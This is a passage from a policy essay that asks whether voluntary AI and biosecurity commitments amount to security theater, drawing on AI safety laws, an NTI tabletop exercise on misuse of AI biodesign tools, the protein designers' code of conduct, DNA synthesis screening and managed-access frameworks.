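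But Schneier didn't think the danger was invented. Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and had fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, those fixes improved actual security, and outsiders can count them. The US government took the danger seriously too. According to the index, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

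The 271 fixes are stronger evidence for giving the model to Mozilla than for keeping it from everyone else. Restricting access helps only if attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. If GPT-5.5 was as good as the institute found, the restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic implied in its announcement.

Schneier does not call the companies' safety promises security theater in either essay. He and Sanders criticize the companies' incentives instead. They argue that people who feared reckless corporate AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the market then turned both into ordinary corporations protecting their investors' money. Such a company may still take useful precautions when they are also good for business, but the precautions that cost money and impress nobody are most at risk.

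### Do promises prevent laws or prepare them?

A common objection is that voluntary promises take the pressure off governments to regulate. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted modest voluntary programs to protect the environment, all three groups became less keen on strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

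These experiments are about the environment, and people may respond differently to AI. But they are good evidence that a modest promise can reassure even people who follow an issue closely. Critics of AI commitments usually assume this.

The September pact seems to fit the pattern. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pact made self-regulation Washington's official response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the pact only "a start". But the pact did little to cause the lack of a federal law, because Trump opposed one anyway and Congress was deadlocked.

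Not all of the government's arrangements with AI companies reassure the public, either. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that officials did not release the rulebook after an August White House meeting meant to clarify how the government would regulate frontier models. Rules that outsiders cannot read work poorly as security theater because they do little to reassure anyone, but they are no easier to check.

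The opposite claim is that voluntary commitments help bring about laws. The companies' 2023 commitments were explicitly meant to advance a legal regime for generative AI, and the signers of the September pact accepted that its measures might eventually be worth turning into law. Several states have already acted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like those companies began publishing voluntarily in 2023. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

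The order of events suggests that the voluntary frameworks served as a model for these laws, but legislators could have come up with the idea on their own. The laws' effect on the companies' promises is clearer. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

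Laws can also make safety commitments vaguer. If a company faces a fine for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a good reason to weaken the wording, and a law that only requires the company to publish a framework doesn't prevent this. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. How much the audits achieve will depend on whether auditors are allowed to judge the framework itself or only check that the company followed it.

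## Would a code of conduct for AI biodesign tools be security theater?

Laws like the one in Illinois apply only to large AI developers, but universities build most of the published AI models for biology, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Many of these models are biological design tools, which learn from biological data to predict or design biological parts such as proteins. Scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines, but biosecurity experts fear that someone could use them to make a pathogen more dangerous. One way to reduce that risk is a code of conduct, a voluntary standard that relies on reputation and professional norms rather than law. Some experts have warned that such codes can become security theater too.

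### A fictional pandemic in Munich

The warning comes from a tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss how to handle an invented crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, held it with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) lists 14 participants, including the director of the German military's microbiology institute, the founder of Concordia AI, and the chief executive and a scientist from Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA.

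In the first of the story's three stages, a suspicious outbreak begins in several cities of an imaginary country and spreads to 12 others. Four weeks later, investigators trace it to an extremist group that engineered the virus with the help of AI biodesign tools and posed as a biotech startup to buy its supplies. By the third stage, a year after that, 60 million people have died.

The participants then played members of a commission of inquiry and judged six ways to prevent another such attack. Three were technical controls: managed access, as with Anthropic's Mythos; built-in screening, which blocks or flags dangerous designs; and limits on who can get the data needed to train such tools. The other three would influence people through incentives, punishment or norms such as codes of conduct. Severance and colleagues give the verdicts in words, without scores, and leave some out:

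| Option | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Moderate to high | Feasible | Low, if done properly |
| Incentives | Promising, especially within a country | Not stated | Low |
| Built-in screening | Medium to high | Medium | Not stated |
| Codes of conduct | Doubtful against determined attackers | Relatively easy | Not stated |
| Punitive measures | Disputed | Doubtful internationally | Not stated |
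| Training-data controls | Disputed | Low | Potentially high |

Participants considered managed access the most promising option. They also liked the idea of funding agencies requiring grantees to follow biosecurity norms. They were less sure about built-in screening, and one said the current tools "aren't very good". Most wanted to reject data controls or try them only in very limited cases, because so much biological data is already public. That objection was partly misplaced, since the proposed controls covered only data that was still private or not yet produced.

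Codes of conduct would be easy to adopt, but participants questioned whether the codes could deter a determined attacker. Several warned that such approaches can become "security theater", using the term much as Schneier does.

The exercise is weak evidence for or against any of the options. NTI invited a small group and didn't publish a vote or say who made each point, so "several" could mean three people or eight. NTI also had a favorite option. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), which NTI published three months before the exercise, proposed a written framework for managed access. The scenario was also what Schneier would call a movie-plot threat, although all six options would apply to many other attacks.

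### Deterring attackers and guiding developers

The same participants strongly agreed that developers of biodesign tools should lead in setting norms. Several cited the voluntary screening of DNA orders as a model, though some of this praise may have come from the two participants who worked for a DNA maker. It seems odd for the same group to recommend voluntary norms and also warn that they can be theater.

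Both views can be right, because a code affects attackers and developers differently. A group that wants to kill millions of people will ignore it. But a scientist who would hate to help such a group may well follow the code, and may therefore restrict access to a risky tool. That restriction can hinder even attackers who ignore the code.

The six options can work together. Managed access can keep a tool from an attacker, but only if the developer adopts it, and a code, a grant condition or a law could each lead the developer to do so. A fair test of a code is whether developers who have it adopt more controls than they would have without it, since no code can deter a determined terrorist.

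### The protein designers' code

Protein designers have had a code of conduct since March 2024. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) grew out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed at first, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and by April 2025 there were 186 signatories. The code also has a separate list of supporters, which includes both of Twist's participants in the Munich exercise.

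Some of the code's ten commitments are definite. Signers promise to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that meet the industry's screening standards, and an auditor could check this from their invoices. Others are much looser. Signers promise to look for and reduce "all meaningful" risks from their software, but they decide for themselves which risks are meaningful, and can carry out each commitment "in ways that are appropriate for them". They sign as individuals, so their universities haven't committed to anything, and the code doesn't assign anyone to check compliance. It also favors openness, and asks signers to limit access only when they have found a meaningful risk that they can't resolve.

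Biodesign developers in general show little sign of having adopted more controls since then. Epoch AI, a research group, collected 1,196 biology-related models released since about September 2024 and found documented safeguards for only 3.2 percent of them. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models. Excluding such language models, only 1.4 percent, or fewer than 20 models, had documented safeguards. Only 3.8 percent of all the models were available solely through an interface that the developer controls. Earlier, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) found safeguards on fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models. The two samples are too different to show a trend.

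These figures make the gap look worse than it is, because many biological models could do little harm and don't need safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The share of risky models with safeguards would be more informative, but Epoch AI's analysis doesn't separate models by risk.

A few cases are more hopeful. The Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale left certain pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for two large biological models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, respectively. Scientists from both organizations signed the code, but it may not have prompted this precaution. Epoch AI did not assess whether the precaution works, but it warns that other people can undo some safeguards once a model's weights are public.

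On this evidence, the protein designers' code may have influenced a few important models, but it has not changed the field. It probably hasn't reassured many people outside the field either, so "unproven" describes it better than "theater". It could become theater if governments cited it as a reason not to require anything more.

### Voluntary screening of DNA orders

The DNA makers that participants praised have a much longer record. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and that usually requires synthetic DNA. In 2009, DNA makers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check what customers order and who they are. The US government issued nonbinding guidance in 2010, according to *Screening State of Play*.

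Experts estimate that 20 percent of orders still go unscreened, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). If so, companies screen about 80 percent, far more than a code that nobody followed would achieve. But the norm isn't the only reason they screen. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that companies have long needed to screen orders to comply with export controls in over 50 countries.

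It is less clear how well the screening works. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts a test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt, who reported in May 2024 that 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill their orders for DNA related to a dangerous virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it said its members had screened the orders correctly.

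If the consortium is right, the test showed only what a trusted customer can buy, whereas the testers in the airport tests posed as ordinary passengers. But the consortium could vouch only for its own members, which were about a third of the companies. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan for a better test in 2024 and 2025 that would vary the type of customer as well as the sequence. This could show how much a customer's reputation matters.

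Some DNA makers now want the government to make screening mandatory. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack calls the current arrangement useful but "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks may win the order. Gammack runs a DNA maker that screens, so a mandate would impose the same costs on his competitors. The protein designers' code slightly reduces the disadvantage of screening, because signers promise to buy DNA from companies that screen.

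On November 5, 2026, the US government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that check orders and customers. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University described the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. The policy does not cover researchers without federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close that gap.

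So voluntary norms didn't remove the pressure for regulation in this industry. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) cites the industry's support for binding rules as one reason screening has gained political momentum. But 17 years passed between the consortium and a rule that covers only some buyers, and AI biodesign tools are changing much faster.

The precedent may also be too encouraging. A DNA maker can refuse each suspicious order, while a developer who has released a model's weights can't take them back. DNA makers also have selfish reasons to be careful. Participants in Munich pointed out that a company could face lawsuits, penalties and a ruined reputation if its product ended up in a biological weapon. A university lab that publishes a free tool has less business to lose, and its field rewards open sharing.

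### Who would test the safeguards?

Severance and colleagues end with recommendations that they say do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. They want governments to set up institutes for AI safety and security, whose work would include rigorously testing the safeguards that industry proposes. The tests would give companies credible evidence that their measures work and help governments learn whether voluntary standards are good enough or stricter rules are needed. The participants had asked for experts to keep evaluating oversight as the risks change, but they had little interest in entirely new regimes.

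Tests like these could replace the argument about theater with a measured failure rate. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target for DNA screening that by 2030, 90 percent of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic red-teaming. They also want to keep attackers from learning which providers are lax, so a government institute might have to publish the overall rate without naming companies. The institute would also need money. The new US policy relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology to carry it out, and Endy told reporters that the funding was uncertain.

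NTI has since described managed access in more detail in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Carter and Butchello observe that many developers had committed to addressing the risks of their tools but had few resources for deciding which tools were risky or what to do about them. This may partly explain why so few models have safeguards.

Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels and would let developers release only the lowest-risk tools in full to everyone. For the highest-risk tools, users who want the whole model would have to prove their identity and show that they have a specific project that needs it. Developers could be less strict with users who access a tool online, since the developer keeps the model and can watch for unusual use. The fictional extremists posed as a startup, so checking affiliation alone might not have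 stopped them, but the checks for riskier tools go further.

Such checks can also keep out honest researchers. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favor people at rich, established institutions. Interviews in NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggest that safeguards on general-purpose AI models already often block harmless biology.

The framework is voluntary, so it has the same problem as the protein designers' code. But Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. A university lab that can't afford to host its own model would then have a practical reason to follow the framework, even if nobody could punish it for refusing.
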